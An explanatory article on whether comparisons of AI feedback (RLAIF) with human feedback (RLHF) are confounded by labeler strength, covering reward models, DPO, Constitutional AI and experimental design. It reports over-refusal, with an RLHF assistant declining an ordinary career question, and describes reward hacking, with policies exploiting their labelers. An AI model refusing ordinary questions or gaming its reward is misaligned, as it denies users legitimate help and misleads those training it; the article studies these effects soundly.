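# Labeler strength as a confound in comparisons of AI feedback with human feedback

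## How human and AI labels train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another language model's judgments instead. The person or model that makes the judgments is the labeler, and the model being trained is the policy. Researchers at Anthropic and Google have reported that AI labels match or beat human ones. These reports are hard to interpret because the labeling model is often much more capable than the policy, so a good result may come from the method or from a strong model passing some of its ability to a weaker one. Labeler strength is therefore a confound, meaning that it changes along with the method being tested and the outcome alone can't separate their effects.

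Both methods belong to post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text from the internet. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists preference training alongside two other kinds of post-training, imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. According to Lambert, RLAIF has become a default method.

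### Demonstrations, comparisons and a reward

A freshly pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B, before any post-training, an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model fills in George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and some facts about the calendar. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects most of this. A teacher, either a person or another model, writes good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability that the model being trained assigns to those answers, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

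*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that Lambert calls canonical, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and OpenAI used roughly 13,000 prompts for the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of GPT-3. For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers, most of them sampled from the fine-tuned models. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one.

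Reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than contractors can supply on demand, so the next stage builds a stand-in. A reward model is a language model with its last layer changed so that it returns one number, a score, for a prompt and an answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual mathematics. Under the Bradley-Terry model of choice, the probability that a labeler prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between their scores $r$:

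$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, $\phi$, to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing this loss:

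$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(m_\phi)\big], \qquad \text{with the margin } m_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

The margin $m_\phi$ is the winner's lead over the loser in points. $D$ is the collection of labeled pairs, $y_w$ is the answer the labeler chose, $y_l$ is the one the labeler rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$. A pair contributes 0.31 to the loss if its winner leads by one point and 1.31 if its winner trails by one point. The correction is larger when the winner trails. The formula has no term for which answer is actually better or for who chose it, so the labels in $D$ are the only evidence of quality at this stage.

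In the last stage the policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy toward the kind of answer that scores well. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts here, without any human labels. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{X},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

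Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of prompts, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model from which training began. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for diverging from the reference. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for an answer that has become a hundred times more likely than it was at the start is about 0.46 points of reward.

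The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on. Far from that text, the policy may find answers that score high but read badly, which researchers call reward hacking. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) may describe a mild case. The trained policies often ended summaries with stray periods and spaces, which the researchers removed before showing the summaries to human evaluators. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies.

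Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shorter route from the same labels to much the same place. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact about the objective above: its best possible policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled to sum to one. Read backwards, this says that the reward equals $\beta \log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the policy's own probabilities can take the place of the scores in the reward-model loss:

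$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the strongest effect on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Training uses no separate reward model and samples no new answers, but the labels matter just as much as before.

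### One pair of summaries, two labelers

Lee and colleagues at Google compared RLHF with RLAIF on summaries of Reddit posts, among other tasks. In one post, the writer bought a friend's computer for 5,000 kr and a monitor for about 2,000 kr, partly with a card that the family shares. The writer's mother is angry and wants the computer returned, and the writer asks who is right. Lee and colleagues print summaries of this post from their trained policies, two of which make a good pair for labeling. Summary 1 gives both prices correctly and mentions the mother's rule about purchases over 2,000 kr. Summary 2 omits the rule but mentions the shared card and the mother's fear of getting ripped off. It also gives the price of the computer as 7,000 kr, which is the total for the computer and monitor. Summary 1 is therefore more accurate, though Summary 2 arguably gives more of the background.

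Under RLHF, a person reads the post and both summaries and picks one. If they pick summary 1, the post and both summaries go into $D$ with summary 1 as the winner. The reward model learns to score summary 1 higher, and reinforcement learning makes the policy slightly more likely to write similar summaries.

Under RLAIF, a model reads the same post and the same two summaries. If it also picks summary 1, the entry in $D$ and the training that follows are the same. If it overlooks the wrong price and picks summary 2, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are swapped and the reward model learns the opposite preference. The two methods differ only in the labeling step. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced RLAIF, describes the pipeline after that step as "exactly the same as RLHF".

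Lee and colleagues came close to this ideal. They took datasets that people had already labeled and trained one reward model on the original labels and another on a model's labels for the same pairs. However, the AI labels were probabilities while the human labels were plain choices, and in the summarization task the two reward models started from different checkpoints because each did slightly better that way.

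### How a model gives a label

The labeling model receives an ordinary text prompt. In Lee and colleagues' set-up, it opens with instructions, which can be a single sentence asking which summary is better or a long rubric that defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A few worked examples may follow. The prompt then gives the post and the two summaries, and ends with the unfinished line "Preferred Summary=".

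The researchers compute the label from the probabilities that the model assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token, rather than from a written answer. They rescale the two probabilities to sum to one. If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.30 and "2" a probability of 0.10, with the rest spread over other tokens, the label is 75% for summary 1. Because models tend to favor one position, the researchers repeat the query with the summaries in reverse order and average the results. If the second query gives summary 1 45%, the final label is 60% for summary 1 and 40% for summary 2.

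A graded label, such as 60-40, trains the reward model a little differently from a human's flat choice. The loss for a 60-40 pair is lowest when the preferred response scores about 0.4 points higher than the other, and it rises if the gap widens further. With a flat choice, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The scores from graded labels therefore reflect the labeler's uncertainty, which helps only if the labeler is uncertain about the pairs that really are close.

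The model can also reason before it chooses. In that variant, the last line of the prompt asks for an explanation of which summary is better. The model writes one, and the researchers append it to the prompt before reading off the two probabilities. Bai and colleagues, who used "(A)" and "(B)" as the options, found that a written rationale usually settles on one option, so the probabilities that follow are close to 0 or 1. They got better policies by clamping these probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. According to Lambert, labelers now commonly reason before choosing, and a newer practice supplies a separate list of grading criteria for each prompt.

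Lee and colleagues also tried a version without a reward model, in which the labeler grades every new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward is the average of the ten possible grades, weighted by the probability the labeler assigns to each and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The policy learns directly from the labeler's grades, but the labeler has to run throughout training.

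Much of the appeal of AI labels is their lower cost. Lee and colleagues estimate that one summarization label costs about $0.06 with GPT-4, at 2023 prices, and $0.67 with a human annotator, excluding the cost of training annotators and setting up the model. The two kinds of label also have different errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. A tired annotator gets some labels wrong in no particular direction. A model biased toward long answers skews the whole dataset toward them, and the reward model will learn that bias.

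### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues introduced RLAIF with Constitutional AI, a method that uses a model's judgment in two stages. In the supervised stage, a model trained with RLHF to be helpful but not harmless answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful response, such as a request for help with breaking into a neighbor's wifi. The same model then critiques its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, the "constitution", and rewrites the answer accordingly. After four rounds per prompt, the researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. In the reinforcement-learning stage, this new model writes two answers to each provocative prompt, and a separate "feedback model" picks the less harmful one according to another randomly drawn principle. This produced 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness, while people supplied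 the 135,296 labels for helpfulness. The reward model, which Anthropic's papers call a preference model, was trained on both sets. Crowdworkers rated the resulting policy more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Where a strong model can enter

An outside model can do four separate jobs in these pipelines. A teacher writes the demonstrations for SFT. A critic writes critiques, and the revised answers then serve as demonstrations. A labeler chooses between two answers. A judge compares the finished policies and decides which counts as better. These names are not standard. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) uses "critic" for the labeler and "evaluator" for the judge.

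Strength has a different effect in each job. A teacher supplies whole answers, and the policy learns to imitate their facts, structure and tone. A critic affects the wording of answers that another model may write. A labeler supplies only one preference per pair, but tens of thousands of preferences can teach a reward model a good deal about what the labeler rewards. Lee and colleagues note that training a reward model on AI labels is a form of distillation, the transfer of one model's behavior into another. A judge doesn't train the policy, but it can still change the result, because a judge that shares the labeler's preferences will tend to favor the policy that learned them.

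An experiment often uses different models for several of these jobs. In a common open-source arrangement that Sharma and colleagues examined, GPT-3.5 had written the demonstrations and the stronger GPT-4 supplied the labels. They attributed nearly all of the improvement from the reinforcement-learning step to that mismatch. In the main experiments of Lee and colleagues, PaLM 2 Large labeled the pairs for a policy built on PaLM 2 Extra-Small, while the rival policy learned from human labels. Replacing the human labeler with PaLM 2 Large changed the source of the labels and also introduced a labeler far more capable than the policy. If the AI-labeled policy wins, either change could explain the result.

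## Separating the effect of the method from the effect of the labeler

A little algebra shows what it would take to divide a gain from AI feedback between the new source of the labels and the strength of the labeler. Let $Y$ be the score of a finished policy, for instance the percentage of test prompts on which a fixed judge prefers its answer to the SFT model's answer. $Y(\text{human})$ is the score after training on human labels, and $Y(\text{AI}, s)$ is the score after training on labels from a model of strength $s$. Choose another labeler, of strength $s_0$, as a reference. Adding and subtracting its score splits the total gain in two:

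$$\underbrace{Y(\text{AI},s)-Y(\text{human})}_{\text{total gain}} \;=\; \underbrace{Y(\text{AI},s_0)-Y(\text{human})}_{\text{method effect}} \;+\; \underbrace{Y(\text{AI},s)-Y(\text{AI},s_0)}_{\text{strength effect}}$$

The method effect is the change in score when the reference model replaces the human labelers. The strength effect is the further change when the stronger model replaces the reference model.

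Suppose a policy trained on human labels scores 60, one trained with a labeler of its own size scores 62, and one trained with a large labeler scores 70. The large labeler's total gain over people is 10 points. With the same-size labeler as the reference, 2 of those points are attributed to the method and 8 to the labeler's strength. If the reference is instead a somewhat better labeler, one that agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, and its policy scores 65, the split becomes 5 and 5, even though the original three scores have not changed.

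The equation holds for any reference labeler, so it doesn't determine which one to use. If the reference is the large labeler itself, the method accounts for all 10 points. If the reference is a labeler so weak that its policy scores 55, the method accounts for −5 points and strength for 15. A claim that strength explains 80% of a gain therefore means little without a named reference labeler. Real scores also have sampling error, which can easily exceed a method effect of 2 points.

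### Three reference labelers

The easiest reference to specify is a labeler with as many parameters as the policy. It suits a developer who has no access to a larger model and wants to know whether AI feedback would still help. But equal size doesn't guarantee equal ability. When Lee and colleagues had one version of PaLM 2 Extra-Small label summaries for another, the labeler had general instruction tuning and the policy had been fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, so each had training that the other lacked.

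A stricter choice is the same checkpoint, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. This tests whether a model can improve from its own judgments, since the only outside help is whatever people wrote into the labeling prompt. The model can improve if it is better at noticing a fault, such as a wrong price in a summary, than at avoiding it while writing. Lee and colleagues ran this test on helpful dialogue and found an improvement, which they call strict self-improvement. The labeler graded the answers directly, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened with a reward model in between.

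Matching the labeler's accuracy to that of people also tests whether the source of a label matters in itself. Researchers usually check the match by comparing how often the model agrees with an annotator to how often two annotators agree. To see why, suppose that the annotators and the model each pick the better answer 85% of the time and err independently. Two annotators then agree on about 75% of pairs ($0.85^2 + 0.15^2$), and so do an annotator and the model.

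For the Reddit summaries, Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that annotators agree with each other on 73–77% of pairs. Their mid-sized labeler, PaLM 2 Small, agreed with the human labels on 73.8% of the pairs where the annotators were highly confident. That figure is within the human range, so PaLM 2 Small seems a natural choice for $s_0$, but those pairs are probably easier than average, and it might fall below the range on the full set. Lee and colleagues also didn't train a policy on its labels, so the score needed for the decomposition is missing.

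Human and AI labelers with the same average accuracy can still make different errors and disagree about many individual pairs. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats human and AI labels as the output of two preference functions, each giving the probability of choosing one answer over another, and defines bias as any difference between the two. Annotators who make random mistakes and a model that always prefers confident wrong answers could both be right 85% of the time, but only the model's mistakes would teach the policy to sound confident when it is wrong. A method effect measured at equal accuracy would include the effect of that difference in errors, which may be what a researcher wants to know about AI labels.

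### Why "confound" is a loose word

In the strict statistical sense, a confounder is something that influences both who gets a treatment and how they fare. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the drug will look harmful, because sicker patients are more likely both to get it and to die. Labeling experiments don't have this structure, because the researchers choose the labeler and its strength is part of that choice.

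Comparing AI feedback with human feedback is like running a drug trial that compares a high dose of a new medicine with an old medicine. A medicine has to be taken at some dose, and AI labels have to come from a model with some level of ability. In a given experiment, "AI feedback" combines a model's labels with that model's strength, its earlier training and the prompt it received. Human feedback also depends on the particular annotators and their instructions. The decomposition can compare one such combination with another, but it can't isolate the effect of a method without a labeler.

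AI feedback may also work by providing a stronger labeler. A developer who switches to it can use a labeler that reads more carefully than a hurried crowdworker. Better labels make a better reward model, which trains a better policy. If AI feedback helps in this way, subtracting the effect of labeler strength also subtracts the benefit of the method. Similarly, a study that controlled for heart health would underestimate how much exercise extends life.

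Alternatively, the method may work only when the labeler is strong enough. Bai and colleagues found that reasoning before choosing made larger models significantly more accurate at picking the better answer. A method built on written reasoning might therefore help little with a small labeler and a lot with a large one, in which case no fixed number of points can be attributed to the method alone.

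In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using some labelers that answered at once and others that reasoned first. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and labelers that answered at once, replacing an 8-billion-parameter labeler with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the policy's best Elo rating, which is computed from pairwise comparisons, by 170 points. With labelers that reasoned first, the same replacement lowered the best rating by 56 points. Neither figure is averaged over repeated training runs, so the drop may be noise, but the results don't support the idea that labeler strength has the same effect for every kind of labeler.

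### Should strength count in the method's favor?

Sharma and colleagues want comparisons to control for labeler strength before crediting AI feedback with a gain. Given the mismatch they found between teacher and labeler, they argue that the field may be overestimating AI feedback. A developer who has a strong model can pass on its ability in other ways, such as fine-tuning on its answers. On this view, a gain that any use of the strong model would have produced is not evidence for preference labeling in particular.

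Controlling for labeler strength also matters in practice, because the gap in capability between labeler and policy eventually closes. A company training the most capable model it has ever built has no stronger labeler to use, so a success with a large labeler and a small policy is a poor guide to what it should expect.

Bai and colleagues take nearly the opposite position. They present AI supervision as a possible way to oversee very capable systems, if the supervisor's ability can "scale proportionally with the capabilities of the actor" and the supervisor stays aligned with its designers' goals. They also report that models identify harms much better as they become more capable. If AI labelers improve with each generation of models, the method has an advantage over RLHF, because crowdworkers don't. Measuring the method's effect only at $s_0$ leaves out that advantage.

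Specifying who is asking resolves part of this disagreement. A developer choosing between an annotation company and a commercially available strong model should care about the total gain, all 10 points in the invented example, regardless of where the labeler's strength came from. But Bai and colleagues' condition is that the supervisor scales in proportion to the actor, which is narrower than "stronger labelers give better policies". A large labeler paired with a tiny policy is far ahead of it, so its success is weak evidence that AI supervision will hold up as policies improve. Better evidence would be a same-size labeler that keeps matching or beating human labelers as the labeler and the policy grow together.

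### The crossed experiment

One experiment could provide all of these comparisons. Researchers would train policies of several sizes, using labels from people in some runs and labels from models of several sizes in others, so that every policy size is paired with every source of labels. The scores below are invented, and the middle column contains the earlier example.

| Source of labels | Small policy | Medium policy | Large policy |
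|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 60 | 75 |
| Small model | 41 | 52 | 60 |
| Medium model | 49 | 62 | 71 |
| Large model | 52 | 70 | 77 |

Each column shows the effect of labeler strength for one policy. The diagonal shows the results when the labeler is the same size as the policy. Those scores are 41, 62 and 77, compared with 40, 60 and 75 for human labelers, so in this imaginary example AI labels remain about as useful as human labels as the policy grows. The large labeler's lead over people shrinks from 12 points for the small policy to 10 for the medium one and 2 for the large one. A laboratory that tested only the small policy with the large labeler would measure the 12-point lead and greatly overestimate the benefit of AI feedback for its largest model.

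The grid is informative only if the rest of the experiment stays fixed. All labelers, human and AI, should see the same prompts and answer pairs, since otherwise some may get easier pairs than others. They should also supply the same number of labels. AI labels are cheap, so an AI labeler could otherwise supply more of them and seem better only because its dataset is larger. One judge, preferably unrelated to any of the labelers, should score every policy.

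Answer pairs sampled from each policy suit that policy's training but differ between columns, while a single shared set will contain answers that some of the policies would never produce. Using one set per column is probably better, since all the comparisons between labelers are within a column.

Raychev and colleagues came fairly close to this design. They used labelers from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, policies from 0.6 to 8 billion and one fixed judge of 32 billion, all from the Qwen3 family. They ran eight of the 20 possible combinations of labeler and policy size, each with either a 4-billion policy or a 4-billion labeler. In a formula fitted to these runs, each doubling of the size of an immediate-answer labeler is associated with a rise of 136 Elo points, and each doubling of policy size with a rise of 176. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 136 points means winning about 69% of comparisons.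 Raychev and colleagues present these figures as descriptive and warn against reading them as causal effects. Using one figure per doubling also assumes that labeler size matters equally for every policy, and the other 12 combinations would have tested that assumption.

Each policy generated new answer pairs throughout training, so different labelers soon judged different answers too. The training program discarded a pair when the labeler's verdicts for the two answer orders canceled out, so a labeler swayed by position would have supplied fewer usable labels.

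In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three policies with each of four sizes of labeler, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The policies came from different model families, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of policy size. A single larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the results. Among labelers that answered without reasoning, larger ones generally led to higher peak scores. But all the policies trained with these labelers ended up exploiting them, earning ever higher rewards in training while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger labelers only delayed this, so the measured effect of labeler strength depends on when training stops, and a crossed experiment needs a stopping rule chosen in advance.

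Neither experiment trained a policy on human labels. Both can estimate the effect of labeler strength, but without $Y(\text{human})$ they can't estimate the effect of the method to compare it with.

### Strength without size

Parameter count is only a rough proxy for labeler strength in these designs, because two labelers of equal size may differ in instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Bai and colleagues used a model that had only been pretrained for labels without written reasoning, and a helpful RLHF model for labels with it, because the RLHF model wrote better reasoning. Their comparison of the two kinds of label therefore also compares two differently trained labelers. To separate the effect of written reasoning from the effect of the labeler's training, they would have needed each model to label both with and without reasoning.

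The prompt can affect the trained policy even when the labeler stays the same. Lee and colleagues trained two summarization policies on labels from PaLM 2 Large. They used a short prompt for one, and for the other a detailed rubric with a request for reasoning. The longer prompt raised agreement with human labels only from 76.1% to 78.0%, but human evaluators preferred the resulting policy's summaries 59% of the time, or about 55% after a correction for length. If the short prompt had gone to a small labeler and the long one to a large labeler, that difference would have looked like an effect of labeler size.

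The reward model trained on the short-prompt labels agreed with held-out human preferences more often (77.9% against 74.2%) but produced the worse policy. Accuracy evidently doesn't measure everything that matters in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) varies the labeling procedure and measures both accuracy and how often a labeler gives two answers to the same prompt the same reward. A tie provides no training signal for favoring either answer, so two procedures with equal accuracy can still differ in how useful their labels are for training.

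Training a labeler for its task may matter more than its size. Raychev and colleagues kept a reasoning labeler at 4 billion parameters and raised its agreement with their fixed judge from 60.0% to 83.2% by training it on that judge's preferences. Size can make little difference after such training. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the average accuracy of task-trained labelers rose only from 62.5% at 0.5 billion parameters to 65.7% at 7 billion. A crossed experiment should therefore give task training to all of its labelers or none of them, and ideally run both versions.

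Training a labeler on the task can also make AI feedback harder to separate from human feedback. The weak labeler in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) first learns from human preference labels and then labels new pairs. Its labels count as AI feedback, though much of the information in them came from people. A fair comparison with human feedback would have to include a policy trained directly on the original human labels.

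## What the original constitutional AI comparison held fixed

In the paper that introduced constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues compared policies trained on AI harmlessness labels with policies trained by ordinary RLHF. Crowdworkers rated the policies trained on AI labels more harmless. The labeler was probably no larger than the largest policies, so a big model passing its ability to a small one is unlikely to explain the main result. But the two kinds of policy differed in where their training started, which answers the labelers saw, what instructions the labelers had, and whether evasive answers counted as good.

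### The five arms

The experiment compares five policies. The helpful-only policy was trained by RLHF with human labels for helpfulness only. The human-feedback policy ("HH RLHF" in the paper, for helpful and harmless) was trained by RLHF with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The supervised constitutional policy ("SL-CAI") went through only the critique-and-revision stage, without reinforcement learning. The two constitutional RL policies ("RL-CAI") started as copies of SL-CAI and were then trained by reinforcement learning with human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. They differ in whether the AI labeler reasoned in writing before answering.

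To score the policies, crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with two of them at a time. At each turn the worker wrote a message, saw one answer from each policy and chose between them. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an earlier Anthropic paper with the same procedure, give the formula that links Elo scores $E$ to win rates. With the sign written out, it is:

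$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(E_A-E_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 200 means winning 76%. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 snapshots, which are saved copies of policies that vary in size and stage of training. Each snapshot appeared in about 680 harmlessness comparisons on average, which is easily enough to detect a lead of 100 points but too few to detect a lead of 10.

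"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" plots the scores as curves, without a table of values, and describes the results mainly as rankings. From least to most harmless, the 52-billion-parameter policies were helpful-only, supervised constitutional, human-feedback, and constitutional RL. The helpful-only policy was more helpful than the human-feedback policy, which was more helpful than the supervised constitutional policy. At a given level of helpfulness, the constitutional RL policies were less harmful than the RLHF policies. Written reasoning seemed to make the constitutional RL policies slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

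The researchers also trained smaller policies and plotted their scores by size. They report constitutional RL's lead in harmlessness as a general result, without limiting it to 52 billion parameters. They make only a modest claim about helpfulness, which is that the policies did well on harmlessness "without a great cost to their helpfulness". In an April 2023 policy summary of Bai and colleagues' work, Anthropic went further and described constitutional RL as both more helpful and more harmless than "standard RLHF".

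### Which model wrote the labels

For the constitutional policy trained without written reasoning, the labeler was a pretrained language model without RLHF. Its prompt included the principle and several worked examples. Bai and colleagues found that using the model's probabilities directly as labels led to much better results than rounding them to 0 or 1.

For the policy with written reasoning, the labeler was a helpful-only RLHF model, so human preferences had shaped it, but only preferences about helpfulness. Its labels were nearly certain, and policies trained on them without clamping learned to give extreme responses. Clamping the probabilities to 20-80 percent helped slightly, and clamping them to 40-60 percent, as in the main runs, helped more. With the narrower range, nearly every label became 60-40 in one direction or the other, no matter how confident the labeler was.

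The labeler for the largest policies appears to have had 52 billion parameters, though the paper doesn't give the labeler's size for each policy. Bai and colleagues plot the calibration of "52B RL-CAI labels", meaning how well the labeler's probabilities match how often it is right. They also describe the harmlessness labels as "generated by the language model itself". They probably had no larger model, since the models in their earlier paper ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

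Models of equal size can still differ in strength, but here the difference doesn't clearly favor the labeler. The labeler without written reasoning was a plain pretrained model, and crowdworkers rated such a model less helpful and less harmless than SL-CAI, the policy at the start of reinforcement learning. The RLHF labeler was more helpful than SL-CAI but also more harmful. Choosing between two answers is a different skill from writing one, and both labelers had some human help from the principles and worked examples. Even so, neither labeler seems to have been a stronger model training a weaker one to be harmless.

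The results for the smaller policies are harder to interpret. If each policy had a labeler of its own size, labeler and policy improved together along the size curve. If a 52-billion-parameter model labeled for all of them, the small policies had a labeler several times their size. The size of the reward model raises the same problem. In the earlier paper, Bai and colleagues trained small policies against reward models of matching size, and a 52-billion-parameter reward model eventually gave the results low scores. The size curve in the constitutional AI paper therefore can't show how much labeler strength mattered.

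None of the reported training runs changed the size of the labeler while keeping the policy fixed. The two constitutional RL policies had differently trained labelers, but the labelers also differed in their use of reasoning, prompt format and clamping. Bai and colleagues tested models of several sizes on 438 comparisons, most of them about harm, but measured only how often the models chose the better answer.

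### What changed along with the labels

All the reinforcement-learning runs used the same training settings and the same set of about 1.28 million prompts. The human-feedback and constitutional policies both learned helpfulness from human labels, so a difference in helpfulness between them is not evidence of how well a model labels helpfulness. Their training otherwise differed in at least eight ways.

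| | Human-feedback policy | Constitutional RL policies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness labeler | Crowdworkers | Language model |
| Guidance for the labeler | Workers' own idea of harm | 16 written principles and worked examples |
| Usual question | Which answer is more harmful? | Which answer is less harmful or more ethical? |
| Form of the label | Flat choice | Probability, clamped if the labeler reasoned first |
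| Number of harmlessness labels | About 44,000 in the earlier paper | 182,831 |
| Source of the answer pairs | Older assistants | SL-CAI |
| Starting model | Pretrained model | SL-CAI |
| Evasive answers | Rewarded by many labels | Rare in the starting model |

The starting model may matter a good deal. Before reinforcement learning, SL-CAI had already learned from about a million demonstrations written by a helpful-only RLHF model. The human-feedback policy had no such demonstrations and had to learn how to behave as an assistant, and how to respond to provocation, entirely through reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues say that they included the supervised stage partly to reduce the amount of exploration needed later.

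The constitutional policies also had a better-matched reward model. SL-CAI had written the answer pairs for the AI labeler, so the reward model at first scored the same kind of text it was trained on. Bai and colleagues suspect that this match improves results. The human harmlessness labels came from conversations with older systems. In the earlier paper by Bai and colleagues, 42,000 of the harmlessness comparisons involved a 52-billion-parameter model trained to act as if it had example conversations in its prompt. Another 2,000 involved answers that a reward model had scored highest among several samples, and none involved the later RLHF policies.

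The AI and human labels also differed in form. The AI labels without written reasoning were probabilities, and switching them to plain choices between two responses made the results much worse. All the human labels were plain choices. The interface recorded how strong each human preference was, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. Graded human labels might have narrowed the gap. But Bai and colleagues attribute the benefit of graded AI labels to the model's good calibration, and crowdworkers' ratings of preference strength might not be as well calibrated.

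The difference in label count is uncertain. If the human-feedback policy used only the 44,000 harmlessness comparisons from the earlier paper, the AI labels outnumbered them by about four to one. But Bai and colleagues mention human-feedback reward models trained on "several hundred thousand" human labels, which is hard to reconcile with 44,000 harmlessness and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons. They don't break down the larger figure.

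With the smaller count, harmlessness would make up about a quarter of the labels for the human-feedback policy, against 57% for the constitutional policies. A higher share of harmlessness labels could make a policy more cautious regardless of who wrote them. The effect is probably small at 52 billion parameters, because Bai and colleagues had found that large reward models are much less sensitive to the mix of labels than small ones.

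### Evasive answers

Training on human labels had made Anthropic's earlier assistants avoid sensitive topics. The human-feedback policy answers a question about the best career path for a woman with "Sorry, I'm unable to provide responses to this", while the constitutional policy with written reasoning gives an ordinary, encouraging answer. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, the human-feedback policy declines in a few words, and the constitutional policy explains why stealing is wrong and suggests assistance programs.

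Bai and colleagues had explained in the earlier paper how their data caused this. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of each pair, and the conversation continued from the answer they picked. The data therefore contained plenty of bad behavior but few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. A flat refusal was easy to learn and hard to improve on if harm was the only criterion. The researchers wanted a model that would explain what was wrong with a request and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation".

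For the constitutional AI tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. They did this because an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" is harmless but useless, and their earlier assistant could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question. They also wanted models to be open about their reasons for refusing, and they hoped to scale up automated red teaming, in which one model tries to provoke another into harmful behavior. Training against such attacks could otherwise produce a model that refuses everything.

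These are sensible goals for a product, but the instruction put the human-feedback policy at a disadvantage. The researchers had collected the policy's labels when they asked only about harm, but the judges applied a newer standard. The workforce had also changed, with most of the labels coming from workers on MTurk and Upwork, while workers from Surge AI did the new tests.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose two policies, A and B, are equally harmless overall. In 100 comparisons, their answers are equally harmless 60 times, and each policy has the less harmful answer in 20 of the other 40. If judges choose at random when harmlessness is equal, each policy wins 50 comparisons. Now suppose A is evasive in 30 of the 60 ties and B never is. Under the new instruction, B wins those 30, half of the other 30 ties, and its original 20, for a total of 65. B then leads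 by about 108 Elo points in "harmlessness", even though the two policies are equally harmless.

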